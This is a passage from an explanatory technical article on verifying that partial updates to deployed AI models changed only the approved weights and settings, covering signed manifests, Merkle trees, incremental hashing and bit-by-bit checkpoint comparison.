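# Verifying partial updates to the weights and configuration of deployed AI models

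## The parts of a deployed model and the kinds of partial update

Verifying a partial update means confirming that a change to a deployed AI model altered the parts its operator intended to alter and nothing else. Operators of language models often make such changes, by retraining some of the weights, attaching a small add-on, rewriting a line of standing instructions or lowering a default setting.

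Partial updating is older than chatbots. *Deep Partial Updating* (Qu, Liu and Thiele, 2020) considers devices such as sensor stations on alpine slopes, where a small neural network detects rockfalls and a server sends improvements over a low-power wireless link. Sending the whole network after every retraining would use too much bandwidth, so the paper proposes sending only the weights that matter most for the new data. Bandwidth still matters for language models that serve the public, but their operators are also accountable for the results of an update.

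### What an operator deploys

Weights, or parameters, make up most of a deployed model by size. They are the numbers that the model learns in training and uses to compute its outputs. They are stored in named arrays called tensors; one layer's weight matrix, for example, is a tensor. A checkpoint is the set of files that holds all the tensors at one version. In safetensors, a common format for weight files from Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes open models, each file has a header that lists every tensor's name, number format, shape and byte position. Anyone who has the file can therefore read any single tensor directly.

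A tokenizer converts text into tokens for the model to process, using whole numbers to stand for words or fragments of words, and converts the model's output back into text. For conversations, a chat template joins the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens to mark whose turn it is. These tokens can differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which descend from the same base model but expect different control tokens; either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. A one-line mistake in a template can therefore do more damage than a sizeable change to the weights.

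The system prompt is a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps use one in every conversation and Anthropic revises it from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, which other companies' programs use to send requests. The same weights can therefore run under different instructions in the apps and through the API on the same day.

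Sampling settings govern how the software picks each next token from the probabilities that the model computes. The best known is temperature. At low values the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at high values it picks unlikely ones more often. Hugging Face's *Generation* describes a configuration object that holds these settings, but a request may not use the values in the model's file. Modular, which makes serving software, documents that its product uses the user's values first, then the model's configuration, then the software's built-in defaults. If the model's configuration leaves temperature blank, an upgrade of the serving software could change it without any change to the model's files. An operator therefore needs to know the effective configuration, meaning the settings a request runs with after all defaults and overrides are applied.

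Routing rules determine which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller versions take over. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models, so the router can change while both main models stay unchanged.

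The last part is the serving software, which loads the weights onto processors, runs the computation and keeps track of each conversation. Some of these parts are distributed together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers weights, configuration files and tokenizers as a single unit. A router or a product's system prompt is often stored elsewhere, and a signature on the model's files covers it only if someone includes it among the signed files.

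### BF16, digests, signatures and commitments

BF16 is a 16-bit number format commonly used to serve language models. It uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction, which gives two to three significant decimal digits. The running example here is a model with 7 billion parameters in BF16. At two bytes each, its weights take up 14 GB. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses the same figure for a model of this size.

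BF16 is too coarse to record very small changes to a weight. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.004 apart, so if a training step adds 0.000003 to a weight of 0.5, the stored value is still 0.5. Miahi and Belilovsky put the threshold for changing the stored value at roughly |w|/256, where |w| is the weight's magnitude. Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy, in which small steps add up until they are large enough to change the BF16 value. A weight can therefore change in the master copy while remaining bit-identical, meaning equal in every stored bit, in the copy that serves users.

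A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short output of fixed length, called its digest. The glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function*, from the US standards agency NIST, requires that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output, or an input that produces an output fixed in advance. For practical purposes, then, two files with the same digest are identical. Different digests don't show how much the files differ, since flipping any one of the example model's 112 billion stored bits gives a digest that looks unrelated to the old one.

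A digital signature ties data to a signer, who creates it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature*, this protects authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality. Signing a manifest, or list of digests, lets one signature cover a whole model. A Merkle tree arranges digests in layers, so a checker can test one piece against a single value at the top. A valid signature is evidence of who approved a version, but it doesn't show whether the approval was sensible.

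A commitment is a short value that its author computes from hidden data and a random number, then publishes. The author can later reveal the data or prove something about it. The commitment is binding, meaning the author cannot change the data afterwards, and hiding, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the data. A bare digest is also binding but is weaker at hiding, because anyone who can guess the file can hash the guess and compare the results.

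### Kinds of partial update

*Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) defines drift as the difference between the new and old weights, Δ = W* − W0, and classifies updates by whether Δ has few non-zero entries, low rank or small overall size. Operators more often think in terms of the permitted set, which is the tensors, positions or settings that an update is approved to change. How well a permitted set can be defined depends on how the update was produced.

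In the simplest case, someone chooses in advance which weights to update. Qu and colleagues first train every weight on the new data to estimate which ones contribute most to the improvement. They record the selection in a binary mask with one digit per weight, then reset the other weights to their old values and train only the selected ones further. In tests on image datasets, this cut the transmitted data by 95.3% on average at similar accuracy. Coarser schemes select whole layers. Either way, Δ must be exactly zero outside the selection, which a checker with both versions can test directly.

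Other updates change few values, but nobody chooses which ones. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores on its answers, trainers repeatedly send fresh weights to serving machines. Miahi and Belilovsky measured models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from three families and found that about 99% of BF16 values did not change in a training step. Nearly every parameter receives a non-zero gradient at each step, but the rounding described above removes most of the resulting changes. For the example model, about 70 million values change, and a compressed patch of about 140 MB can replace the 14 GB transfer. *NeMo-DCR* (2026), which describes a system for delivering such patches to very large models, cites change rates of 1.5–2.0% from other work. It also warns that a rare error persists into every later version, because each patch builds on the bits the previous one left.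 Sparsity alone offers no protection, since nobody approved those particular 70 million positions and an unwanted change could be among them.

An adapter adds to the original weights without changing them. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual kind, the change to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter needs only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) trained adapters with 2.1 million parameters on a model with 1.28 billion, or 0.16% as many. Almost all of an adapter's values change at each training step, so *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), another scheme for synchronising weights, sends adapters whole and the base model as a short list of changes. While the adapter stays in its own file,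 checking that the base model is unchanged is about as easy as any check in this field. Merging the adapter into the base matrix can change every entry of that matrix.

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, but the share it does change varies widely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, left 6–15% of parameters unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5–96.0% unchanged over a whole run. At those rates, supervised fine-tuning would change roughly 6 to 6.6 billion values in the example model, and reinforcement learning 0.3 to 2.2 billion. These counts are probably a little low, because the comparison treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than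 0.00001, and neighbouring BF16 values are closer together than that for weights smaller than about 0.002.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes were spread over nearly all the matrices, except the small layer-normalization tensors, and that the change to each matrix was close to full rank. A reinforcement-learning update can therefore be sparse and still fail any test for low rank, while a merged adapter passes that test even though it may change every entry. For an ordinary full fine-tune, an accurate list of the weights allowed to change covers the whole model, so verifying that nothing else changed rules out very little.

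A settings edit can change how a deployed model behaves without changing its weights. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. One lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. Another added a system-prompt instruction that capped the length of replies. The third was a software bug rather than a settings edit. Code meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, kept clearing it every turn. The underlying weights were unaffected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), so even a perfect comparison of checkpoints would have found no difference during this period.

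### Three claims that sound like one

"We changed only the refusal style" can mean at least three things:

- Only the permitted set changed.
- The version that someone checked is the version now running.
- Behaviour changed only as intended.

A verifier can determine whether a change stayed inside the permitted set by comparing the old and new files. Confirming what is running requires evidence from the machines that answer requests, and confirming how the model behaves requires examining its answers. None of these three claims follows from the others.

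Suppose an operator approves an edit that sets a handful of weights to zero in OLMo-7B, an open model of about the example's size. A comparison shows that exactly those values changed, and every server has loaded the checked file. The edit may still have ruined the model. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed a few "super weights" in OLMo-7B, its perplexity on a standard text collection rose from 9.59 to 42,024 (higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well). In five other models, zeroing weights chosen only for their large magnitude had no measurable effect. The number of changed parameters is a poor guide to how much behaviour will change, and their magnitude apparently is too.

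The Claude Code case also shows that the version a developer checks can differ from the version users run. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems internally, partly because of an experiment that ran only on internal servers. A separate change to how the tool displayed reasoning also hid the clearing fault in most command-line sessions. One of Anthropic's remedies was to have more staff use the exact public build.

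### Who is checking

An operator with both checkpoints is in the best position to verify an update, because it can compare the two 14 GB files and find exactly which bits differ. It still needs evidence of what its servers are running, and like anyone else, it has to test the model's behaviour.

An auditor, such as a regulator or a platform's reviewer, may have to judge an update without seeing the weights because the developer keeps them secret. In the scheme proposed by Shang and colleagues, the base model's provider publishes a commitment to the old weights. The party that fine-tuned the model publishes a commitment to the new weights, with a proof that the change Δ has a declared form, such as a rank of at most 8. The auditor can reject a false claim with overwhelming probability and learns nothing more about the weights. But the proof covers only the committed weights, and a server could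 be running different ones. The paper acknowledges that the proof also does not establish that a permitted change is harmless. A hidden harmful behaviour that fits within rank 8 would pass.

A customer with only API access can send inputs and read outputs. Because sampling makes answers vary between requests, a single odd reply proves little, and the customer usually has to compare many answers from before and after an update. Even Anthropic, which had its own code and a stream of user reports, at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation and took more than a week to confirm the cause of the clearing fault. Tests through one route can also miss faults in another. The faults were in Claude Code and related products, not in the API, so careful tests through the API in those weeks would have correctly found no change there, even though Claude Code had become worse.

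## Recording the approved version and declaring what may change

To show that an update changed only the intended parts of a model, an operator needs a reliable record of the model before the update and a statement of what the update may change. The operator should sign both before anyone sees the result, because a list of permitted changes based on the observed differences would always match them.

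### The signed manifest

A manifest records the approved version by pairing each file's path with its digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest for the weights, configuration and tokenizer. With separate signatures, a user has to fetch and check several, and someone could combine last month's tokenizer with this month's weights. Both signatures would be valid even though nobody had approved the combination.

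OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for such manifests from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program hashes every file in the model's directory and signs the list of paths and digests. It writes the result to a separate file, leaving the model's files unchanged. The signature file also contains the material needed to check the signature, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, maintains the tool that most OMS users run.

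CoSAI advises signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, but according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it signs them just before publishing. That signature protects the model from then on, but it doesn't show whether anyone altered the model earlier. For a baseline, the operator should sign the exact files its evaluators tested, as soon as it approves them.

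Sigstore's *model_signing* verifies a model in two steps. It first checks the signature and recovers the signed list. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the new list with the signed one. The person running the check must specify the expected signer, because otherwise an attacker could alter the model and re-sign it under another name. CoSAI recommends verifying after download and again just before loading the model into memory.

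The comparison has to cover the whole list, including the file paths. Sigstore's *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects* notes that a verifier that only looks up each file's digest in the list can miss a renamed file, a deleted file or two files with exchanged names. If one file holds the first half of a model's layers and another holds the second half, swapping their names leaves both digests on the list, so the check still passes.

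Files outside the manifest are another weak point. The tool skips files that belong to the git version-control system, and Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* shows how a signer can exclude others, such as a readme. Sigstore's *Releases* also lists an option to ignore any file in the directory that the manifest doesn't list. With that option on, a stray adapter or chat template would pass verification, and the serving software might load it. An operator checking a partial update should leave the option off and keep exclusions to a minimum.

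The same release notes record a bug that version 1.0.1 fixed. When verification failed, the command-line tool could also print that verification had passed and exit with a success code. An automated pipeline that relied on the exit code would have accepted an altered model. Operators can guard against such faults by corrupting a copy of the model and confirming that their verifier rejects it.

Signing keys can also leak. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the default method, in which the signer receives a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. The certificate names the developer or automated job that signed, and the tool records the signing in an append-only log. A rogue employee could still sign a model, but the company would find the entry if it monitors the log.

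### How finely to divide the model

A mismatched digest shows only that something in the unit it covers changed, so smaller units locate a change more precisely. The table compares units for the 14 GB example model, assuming 32-byte digests, three files of equal size and 300 tensors.

| Unit | Number of digests | Total size of digests | Weights covered by one digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 | 32 bytes | 7 billion |
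| File | 3 | 96 bytes | 2.3 billion |
| 1 GB section of a file | 15 | 480 bytes | Up to 500 million |
| Tensor | 300 | 9.6 KB | 16.8 million in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix |
| 4 KB block | 3.4 million | 109 MB | 2,048 |
| Single weight | 7 billion | 224 GB | 1 |

The last row is impractical because the digests would take up sixteen times as much space as the model. An operator who needs that much detail should keep the old checkpoint and compare the values directly.

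Sigstore's tool supports digests for whole files and for sections of files, which it calls shards. Its developers mention tensor digests only as a future possibility. They have also raised the default shard size from about 1 MB to 1 GB. In *change default shard size to 1GB*, spencerschrock (2025) reported that this made manifests 99.9% smaller and hashing 5–87% faster. Large shards suit checking whether a download is intact, but they are less useful for verifying a partial update, because a 1 GB shard can hold about 30 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. If a permitted update changes one of them, the shard's digest changes too, so it can't show whether the others stayed the same.

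Tensor digests fit this case much better. If 299 of the 300 match, those tensors are unchanged, and only the permitted one needs closer inspection. Repacking the tensors into different files also changes the file digests but not the tensor digests.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes this kind of record for large models, with a digest for each weight tensor and a single value over all of them. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and expires on 2 October 2026. Its formula hashes only the tensor. A safer version would also hash the tensor's name, shape and number format, because the same bytes can represent different numbers. The 16 bits that mean 1.0 in BF16 mean 1.875 in FP16, another common 16-bit format.

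### Checking one block with a Merkle tree

Block digests can locate a change to within 2,048 weights, but the list of digests is 109 MB. A Merkle tree lets a checker test any one block without the list.

To build the tree, a program cuts the 14 GB into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one, which gives about 3.42 million digests, called leaves. It then hashes neighbouring digests in pairs, leaving about 1.71 million, and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. The operator signs only the root. Each level halves the number of digests, and 3.42 million lies between 2²¹ (2.1 million) and 2²² (4.2 million), so the tree has 22 levels above the leaves.

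To test a block, the checker hashes it, joins the result with the digest of the neighbouring block (its sibling), and hashes the pair. It repeats this at each level up to the root. If the final result equals the signed root, the block is the approved one. The checker needs one 32-byte sibling digest for each of the 22 levels, so the proof takes 704 bytes. Building the tree still requires reading all 14 GB once, but afterwards a machine can check each block as it reads from disk.

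Fixed-size blocks do not always line up with tensor boundaries. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in BF16 fills 8,192 blocks if it starts at a block boundary. If it starts partway through a block, the blocks at its two ends also contain parts of neighbouring tensors, and a mismatch there could come from a permitted change or a forbidden one. Lengthening the file header shifts all the data after it, which changes nearly every block's digest even though no weight has changed. An operator can avoid both problems by building a separate tree for each tensor and then another over their roots.

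Even small blocks help little with the scattered updates that reinforcement learning produces. With about 70 million values changed per training step, the example model would have about 20 changed values per block on average. If the changes fell at random, the chance that even one of the 3.4 million blocks stayed the same would be about 0.4%. Practically every digest would change, so the tree could not be used to tell whether the update was the right one.

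### Writing the declaration

The declaration turns the permitted set into something a program can check. Suppose the operator of the example model wants to retrain one attention matrix and lower the default temperature. Its declaration could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base version | Version 41, with the digest of its signed manifest |
| New version | 42 |
| Permitted tensors | The attention output matrix of layer 20 |
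| Permitted positions | All entries of that matrix |
| Permitted settings | Default temperature, from 1.0 to 0.8 |
| Limits on size | At most 5 million entries change, none by more than 0.02 |
| Everything else | Forbidden |

The base digest ties the update to one starting version. Applying the same patch to another version, such as version 40, could produce a model that nobody has tested. CoSAI suggests computing a single root hash over the manifest so that other documents can refer to the whole model by one value. The declaration can use that hash as the base digest.

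When the operator chooses which weights an update may change, the declaration needs a mask that marks them. At one bit per weight, a mask for 7 billion weights is 875 MB, so it is easier to store the mask separately and put its digest in the declaration. With the method of Qu and colleagues, the operator would sign the mask after the first round of training and before the final training of the selected weights. In ordinary reinforcement learning, nobody chooses the positions, so the operator can declare only which tensors may change and by how much.

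The size limits need to account for the number format. In BF16, neighbouring values between 0.25 and 0.5 are about 0.002 apart, so a cap of 0.001 would forbid any change to a weight in that range, while smaller weights could move by several steps. A limit expressed in BF16 steps, or as a fraction of each weight, avoids this.

Limits are good at catching corruption. If a fault flips the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which any sensible cap would reject. Limits are much less useful for ensuring that an update is harmless. Zeroing a handful of weights ruined OLMo-7B, and almost any limit on the number of changes would have allowed it.

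A declaration needs to give exact values for settings, because one that only permits a change to "temperature" would also allow a value of 2.0. For a long text such as a system prompt, the operator can give the digests of the old and new versions. The digests matter most when the prompt is stored outside the model's directory, where the manifest does not cover it.

The check that everything else is unchanged has to cover more than the values of the other weights. It should also fail if a file is added, missing or renamed, if a new tensor appears, or if a tensor's shape or number format changes. The operator lists what may change and the checker rejects any other change, so parts that everyone forgot about are protected by default.

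The version number guards against rollback, in which someone replaces the current model with an older one. The old model still has a valid signature, and Sigstore's method deliberately lets people verify a signature long after its certificate has expired. Monitoring the log would not expose the swap, because the company did sign that version. A serving machine can prevent the swap by storing the highest version number it has accepted and rejecting anything lower. It has to keep that number where someone who can replace the model files cannot reset it. If the operator wants to return to version 41 after a bad update, it can reissue its files as version 43.

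OMS has no built-in place for all this. Maruseac and colleagues describe an optional section for custom fields but list support for it as future work, so for now an operator would probably have to sign the declaration as a separate document that cites the manifest. Sharif's draft links its records in a similar way, by including in each one the digest of the one before.

### Signing without hashing everything again

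Hashing time is proportional to the model's size, and Sigstore's developers expect hashing to be the slowest part of signing. At an assumed 1 GB per second, hashing the example model would take 14 seconds and hashing a 500 GB model would take more than eight minutes, even if the only change were a 1 KB edit to a readme file.

Incremental signing, a proposed addition to Sigstore's tool, would avoid the wait to rehash unchanged files. The user supplies the old manifest and a list of the files that changed. The tool hashes the listed files and any new ones, drops deleted files from the manifest, and copies the old digests for the rest. It then signs the combined manifest. Sigstore's release notes up to version 1.1.1 don't mention this feature, and the standard signing function in *model_signing.signing* hashes the model on every call.

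For a partial update, this method assumes that unlisted files have not changed, which is what the operator wants to check. Suppose an update should change only the tokenizer, but a faulty script also alters a weight file. The user lists only the tokenizer, so the program copies the old digest for the weight file without opening it. The new signature is cryptographically valid even though the manifest does not match the files on disk.

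Verifying the full model exposes the error, because the altered weight file doesn't match its copied digest. The same error would occur if the user took the list from git's comparison with the last commit and the script had already committed its change, since git would report no difference. Incremental signing is reasonably safe as long as every later verification reads the actual files. If the verifier also reuses stored digests to save time, it never reads the altered file and misses the error.

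The operator of a 14 GB model has little reason to risk recording a baseline that doesn't describe the real files. Even for a 500 GB model, avoiding that risk is worth a few minutes of hashing.

### Incremental hashing

Cryptographers have gone further and designed hash functions whose digests are cheap to update. Bellare, Goldreich and Goldwasser introduced the idea in 1994. In one of their constructions, the data consists of blocks b₁ to bₙ, treated as numbers, and the digest is

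H = g₁^b₁ × g₂^b₂ × … × gₙ^bₙ (mod p),

where p is a large prime and each position has its own fixed base g. To replace block bᵢ with bᵢ′, a program multiplies the old digest by gᵢ raised to the power bᵢ′ − bᵢ. The work depends on the size of the edit, however large the rest of the file is.

Later designs, including homomorphic set hashes, use simpler operations. One version hashes each block together with its position and adds up the results:

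D = h(1, b₁) + h(2, b₂) + … + h(n, bₙ) (mod q).

Here q has to be much larger than an ordinary digest, because otherwise an attacker could search for a different set of blocks with the same sum. Replacing a block means subtracting its old term and adding the new one:

D′ = D − h(i, bᵢ) + h(i, bᵢ′).

For an edit to one 4 KB block of the example model, that takes two block hashes instead of 3.4 million. A Merkle tree allows something similar but requires recomputing the 22 digests between the block and the root.

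These calculations don't read the untouched blocks. If an edit to block 5 also accidentally corrupts block 9, the updated digest D′ is the same as if block 9 were intact. D′ is the digest of the file that the edit should produce, which may differ from the file on disk.

A checker can apply the declared edit to the signed digest of the old version to predict the new digest, D′, and then hash the whole new file from scratch. If the two values agree, the declared edit took place and nothing else changed. The full hash takes as long as before, but the checker doesn't need a copy of the old 14 GB checkpoint, only its digest and the old contents of the edited blocks. This works only if the declaration contains the exact new values. If it only says which weights may change and by how much, the checker needs both versions.

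## Comparing old and new weights bit by bit

An operator that has both the old and new checkpoints can compare them bit by bit to get an exact list of the weights that changed, then check that list against its declaration. For the 14 GB example model, the comparison usually takes seconds. The result is certain as long as the program compares the stored bits rather than the numbers they represent.

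### The procedure

The old checkpoint has to be the approved one, so the operator first verifies it against the signed manifest that the declaration cites. A developer's working copy of the old version might already contain the stray change that the comparison is meant to find. The comparison then has five steps:

1. Read the headers of both checkpoints and match the tensors by name, shape and number format.
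2. Compare the raw bytes of each matched pair.
3. For each pair that differs, list the changed positions with their old and new values.
4. Check that the declaration permits each position to change and that each change is within the size limits.
5. Account for every tensor that appears in only one checkpoint.

In step 2, the program reads each BF16 weight as a 16-bit integer and combines the old and new integers with XOR, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ. A result of zero means the weight is bit-identical. Miahi and Belilovsky build their patches with a similar bitwise comparison, which finds every changed position in one pass over the two checkpoints. Their patches store the new values because adding a rounded difference to an old value may not give exactly the new one. If the operator's list also stores new values, anyone with the old checkpoint can use the list to rebuild the new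 one and confirm its digest.

In step 4, let mᵢ be 1 if the declaration permits weight i to change and 0 if it doesn't. The update fails if any weight with mᵢ = 0 has different bits in the two versions. Qu and colleagues enforce the same condition with their mask during training, and also cap the number of changed weights at a chosen fraction of the total. Comparing the two versions independently confirms that the training code enforced both limits.

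Step 5 catches renamed tensors. If one name has disappeared, another has appeared, and both tensors have the same digest, the tensor was probably renamed. Serving software finds tensors by name, and some of it fills a missing tensor with random values and only prints a warning. If two matrices of the same shape have exchanged names, no name is missing, but step 2 reports nearly every entry of both as changed. Comparing digests across names then reveals the swap.

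### Example: a stray change to a normalization tensor

The declaration for version 42 permits up to 5 million changes to the attention output matrix of layer 20, none larger than 0.02. Suppose the comparison finds the same 300 names, shapes and formats in both checkpoints, and gives these results:

| Tensor | Entries | Entries changed | Largest change | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 attention output matrix | 16,777,216 | 3,912,406 | 0.011 | Yes |
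| Layer 20 normalization tensor | 4,096 | 37 | 0.0078 | No |
| The other 298 tensors | About 7 billion | 0 | 0 | No |

The update fails because of the normalization tensor. Each of its weights scales one component of the vectors that pass through the layer. In this example, 37 of the weights changed from 1.0 to the next BF16 value, 1.0078. In hexadecimal, each stored value went from 3F80 to 3F81, a difference of one bit.

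Limits on the whole model would not have caught this, because the total number of changed weights is still under 5 million and the largest change is still under 0.02. File digests would not have helped either, since both tensors are probably in the same file. One possible cause is a training script that selected tensors by name pattern and matched one extra tensor.

The operator can copy the 37 old values back and run the comparison again. Evaluators who have already tested the model's behaviour need to repeat their tests, because the version they tested had the stray change. Adding the normalization tensor to the declaration afterwards would only make the declaration match the result.

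### Missed changes and false alarms

Programmers rarely test decimal numbers for exact equality, because two correct calculations can round differently. They often use a tolerance instead. The function allclose in NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, accepts two values if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|,

where atol is 10⁻⁸ and rtol is 10⁻⁵ by default. Neighbouring BF16 values usually differ by at least 0.4%, so the defaults miss only changes to weights very close to zero. But people often loosen the tolerance. With atol at 0.001, a weight of 0.05 can move by four BF16 steps without detection, and so can every other weight of that size in the model. Comparing stored weights involves no calculation that could round differently, so there is no reason to allow a tolerance.

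NaN ("not a number") is the result of an undefined calculation, such as zero divided by zero. In floating-point arithmetic, NaN is unequal to everything, including itself, so a numerical comparison reports an unchanged NaN as a change. NaN can also hide a change. If corruption turns a weight into NaN, the size of the change is also NaN, and the test "is the change greater than 0.02?" returns false, so a program that rejects only changes above 0.02 would accept the corrupted weight. Accepting only changes of at most 0.02 is safer, because NaN fails that test too.

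Zero has two forms, +0 and −0, which differ in the sign bit but are equal in a numerical comparison. Replacing one with the other seldom affects a model's answers, but it changes the file's digest. Software that removes weights by multiplying them by zero turns each negative weight it removes into −0, so a change in how a script does this could flip millions of sign bits. A comparison program can count these changes separately so the operator doesn't have to investigate each one.

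Shared tensors can also make a comparison misleading. Many language models use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into scores for the next token. Some programs save this matrix once, and others save it under two names. A program that visits both names counts each change twice, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it can overcount by up to 131 million entries. If only the new checkpoint omits the second name, the program reports a missing tensor even if no weight has changed. The declaration should list both names as one tensor. Otherwise someone could approve a change to the model's output side without realising that it also changes the input side.

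Saving a checkpoint again can change its file digest without changing any weight, for example because the program writes the tensors in another order or adds a note to the header. *llama-gguf-hash* is a tool for GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. It hashes each tensor separately, so a user can check the tensors even after someone has edited the metadata. A script in Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools* sorts the fields before hashing them, so their order doesn't affect the result. The script can also hash individual metadata fields, which is important because GGUF metadata includes the tokenizer, and a change there can make a file process text differently even if its tensors are unchanged.

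The choice of hash function also matters. Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2025) describes a tool that can check a file against a manifest. The tool offers SHA-256 but defaults to xxh64, a fast 64-bit hash. xxh64 is adequate for catching accidental corruption, but it is not designed to resist someone searching for different data with the same hash, so an operator worried about tampering should choose SHA-256.

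### Git-Theta's test for changes

Most tools for tracking versions of a model treat its checkpoint as one large file. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends the version-control system Git to track each tensor separately. When a user compares two versions, it lists the tensors added, removed or modified. This is close to what an operator needs, but Git-Theta is designed to ignore very small changes.

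Git-Theta sometimes stores only the change to a tensor and rebuilds the full values later. Different machines or software libraries can round that calculation differently, and with an ordinary hash, a single different bit would make the tensor look modified. Git-Theta therefore uses a locality-sensitive hash, which usually gives the same output for inputs that are close together. It first compares shapes and number formats, then the hashes. If two versions of a tensor are less than 10⁻⁸ apart in Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), there is at least a 99% chance that they get the same hash. For distances between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, Git-Theta also checks them with allclose.

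The number format determines how much this test can miss. In BF16, a change of one step is smaller than 10⁻⁸ only for weights below about 0.000002. In 32-bit format the steps are much finer, so a weight of 0.01 can change by ten steps and stay under the threshold. Such a change is very unlikely to affect the model's answers, but Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't guarantee this. If the test detects no change in a tensor, Git-Theta keeps a reference to the old values, so a user who retrieves the new version after a missed edit gets the old weights for that tensor.

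A deliberate change could be much larger and still go undetected. The hash uses 16 hash functions, each of which projects the tensor onto a random line and records roughly where it lands. Because a large matrix can change in far more ways than 16 projections can distinguish, someone who knew the lines could calculate a large change that leaves every projection the same. An accidental change is very unlikely to do this, and the hash was apparently never meant to stop an attacker, but this weakness means it can't replace a cryptographic digest.

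Git-Theta is also slow. It took more than 14 minutes to add an 11.4 GB checkpoint, while Git LFS, an extension that hashes and copies the whole file, took under two and a half minutes. Git-Theta spends the extra time processing each tensor and compressing what it stores. It is a reasonable way to keep a model's history, but an operator should still verify the update by comparing the raw bytes separately.

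### Time and cost

The work grows in proportion to the model's size. For the example model, the program reads two checkpoints of 14 GB each, or 28 GB in total. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 TB in BF16, so comparing two versions means reading 4 TB. Checking whether two integers are equal takes a processor almost no time, so the program spends most of its time reading the checkpoints.

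Measurements of how fast servers load models give a good idea of that speed. *Loading Model Weights with InstantTensor*, from the documentation of the serving program vLLM, reports that the default loader read a 30-billion-parameter model onto one GPU at 1.1 GB/s and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 onto eight GPUs at 4.3 GB/s. A faster loader reached 45 GB/s on the same eight GPUs. Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues (2025) found in *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* that ordinary loading uses storage poorly because it builds each tensor in main memory before copying it to the GPU. Their loader reached 26.4 GB/s, according to the project page *fastsafetensors 0.5.0*. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* reports a real load from shared network storage that ran at only about 0.124 GB/s.

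| Reading speed | Two versions of the example model (28 GB) | Two versions of a trillion-parameter model (4 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.124 GB/s | 4 minutes | 9 hours |
| 1.1 GB/s | 25 seconds | 1 hour |
| 4.3 GB/s | 7 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 26.4 GB/s | 1 second | 2.5 minutes |
| 45 GB/s | 0.6 seconds | 1.5 minutes |

Even the slowest case is practical if the operator releases updates every few weeks. NVIDIA attributes the slow load mainly to small reads, so a program that reads in large pieces should be much faster on the same storage. The program can compare one piece at a time, so it doesn't need to hold both checkpoints in memory. Several machines can also share the work, each comparing different tensors.

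An operator that has signed tensor digests of the old version can hash only the new one, which halves the data it has to read, but hashing takes more processor time than comparing. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, which took up 8.6 GB in the paper's tests, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU. At that rate, the example model would take about 42 seconds and the trillion-parameter model about 1.7 hours. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) similarly estimates tens of minutes for models close to 1 TB, but gives no measurements for that figure.

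Graphics processors can hash much faster than CPUs. On one workstation card, Gan and Ghodsi ran SHA-256 up to 30 times faster than on the CPU, and a hash function that the CPU had no special instructions for up to 269 times faster. Their tool can also produce one digest per layer, partly for use with fine-tuning that leaves some layers frozen. It builds a Merkle tree, so its result differs from the ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same bytes. The old and new digests therefore have to come from the same method, or every tensor will appear to have changed.

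Digests alone would not have shown that 37 normalization weights each moved by one step, so the old checkpoint is worth keeping at least until the update has passed every check.

### Why a random sample is not enough

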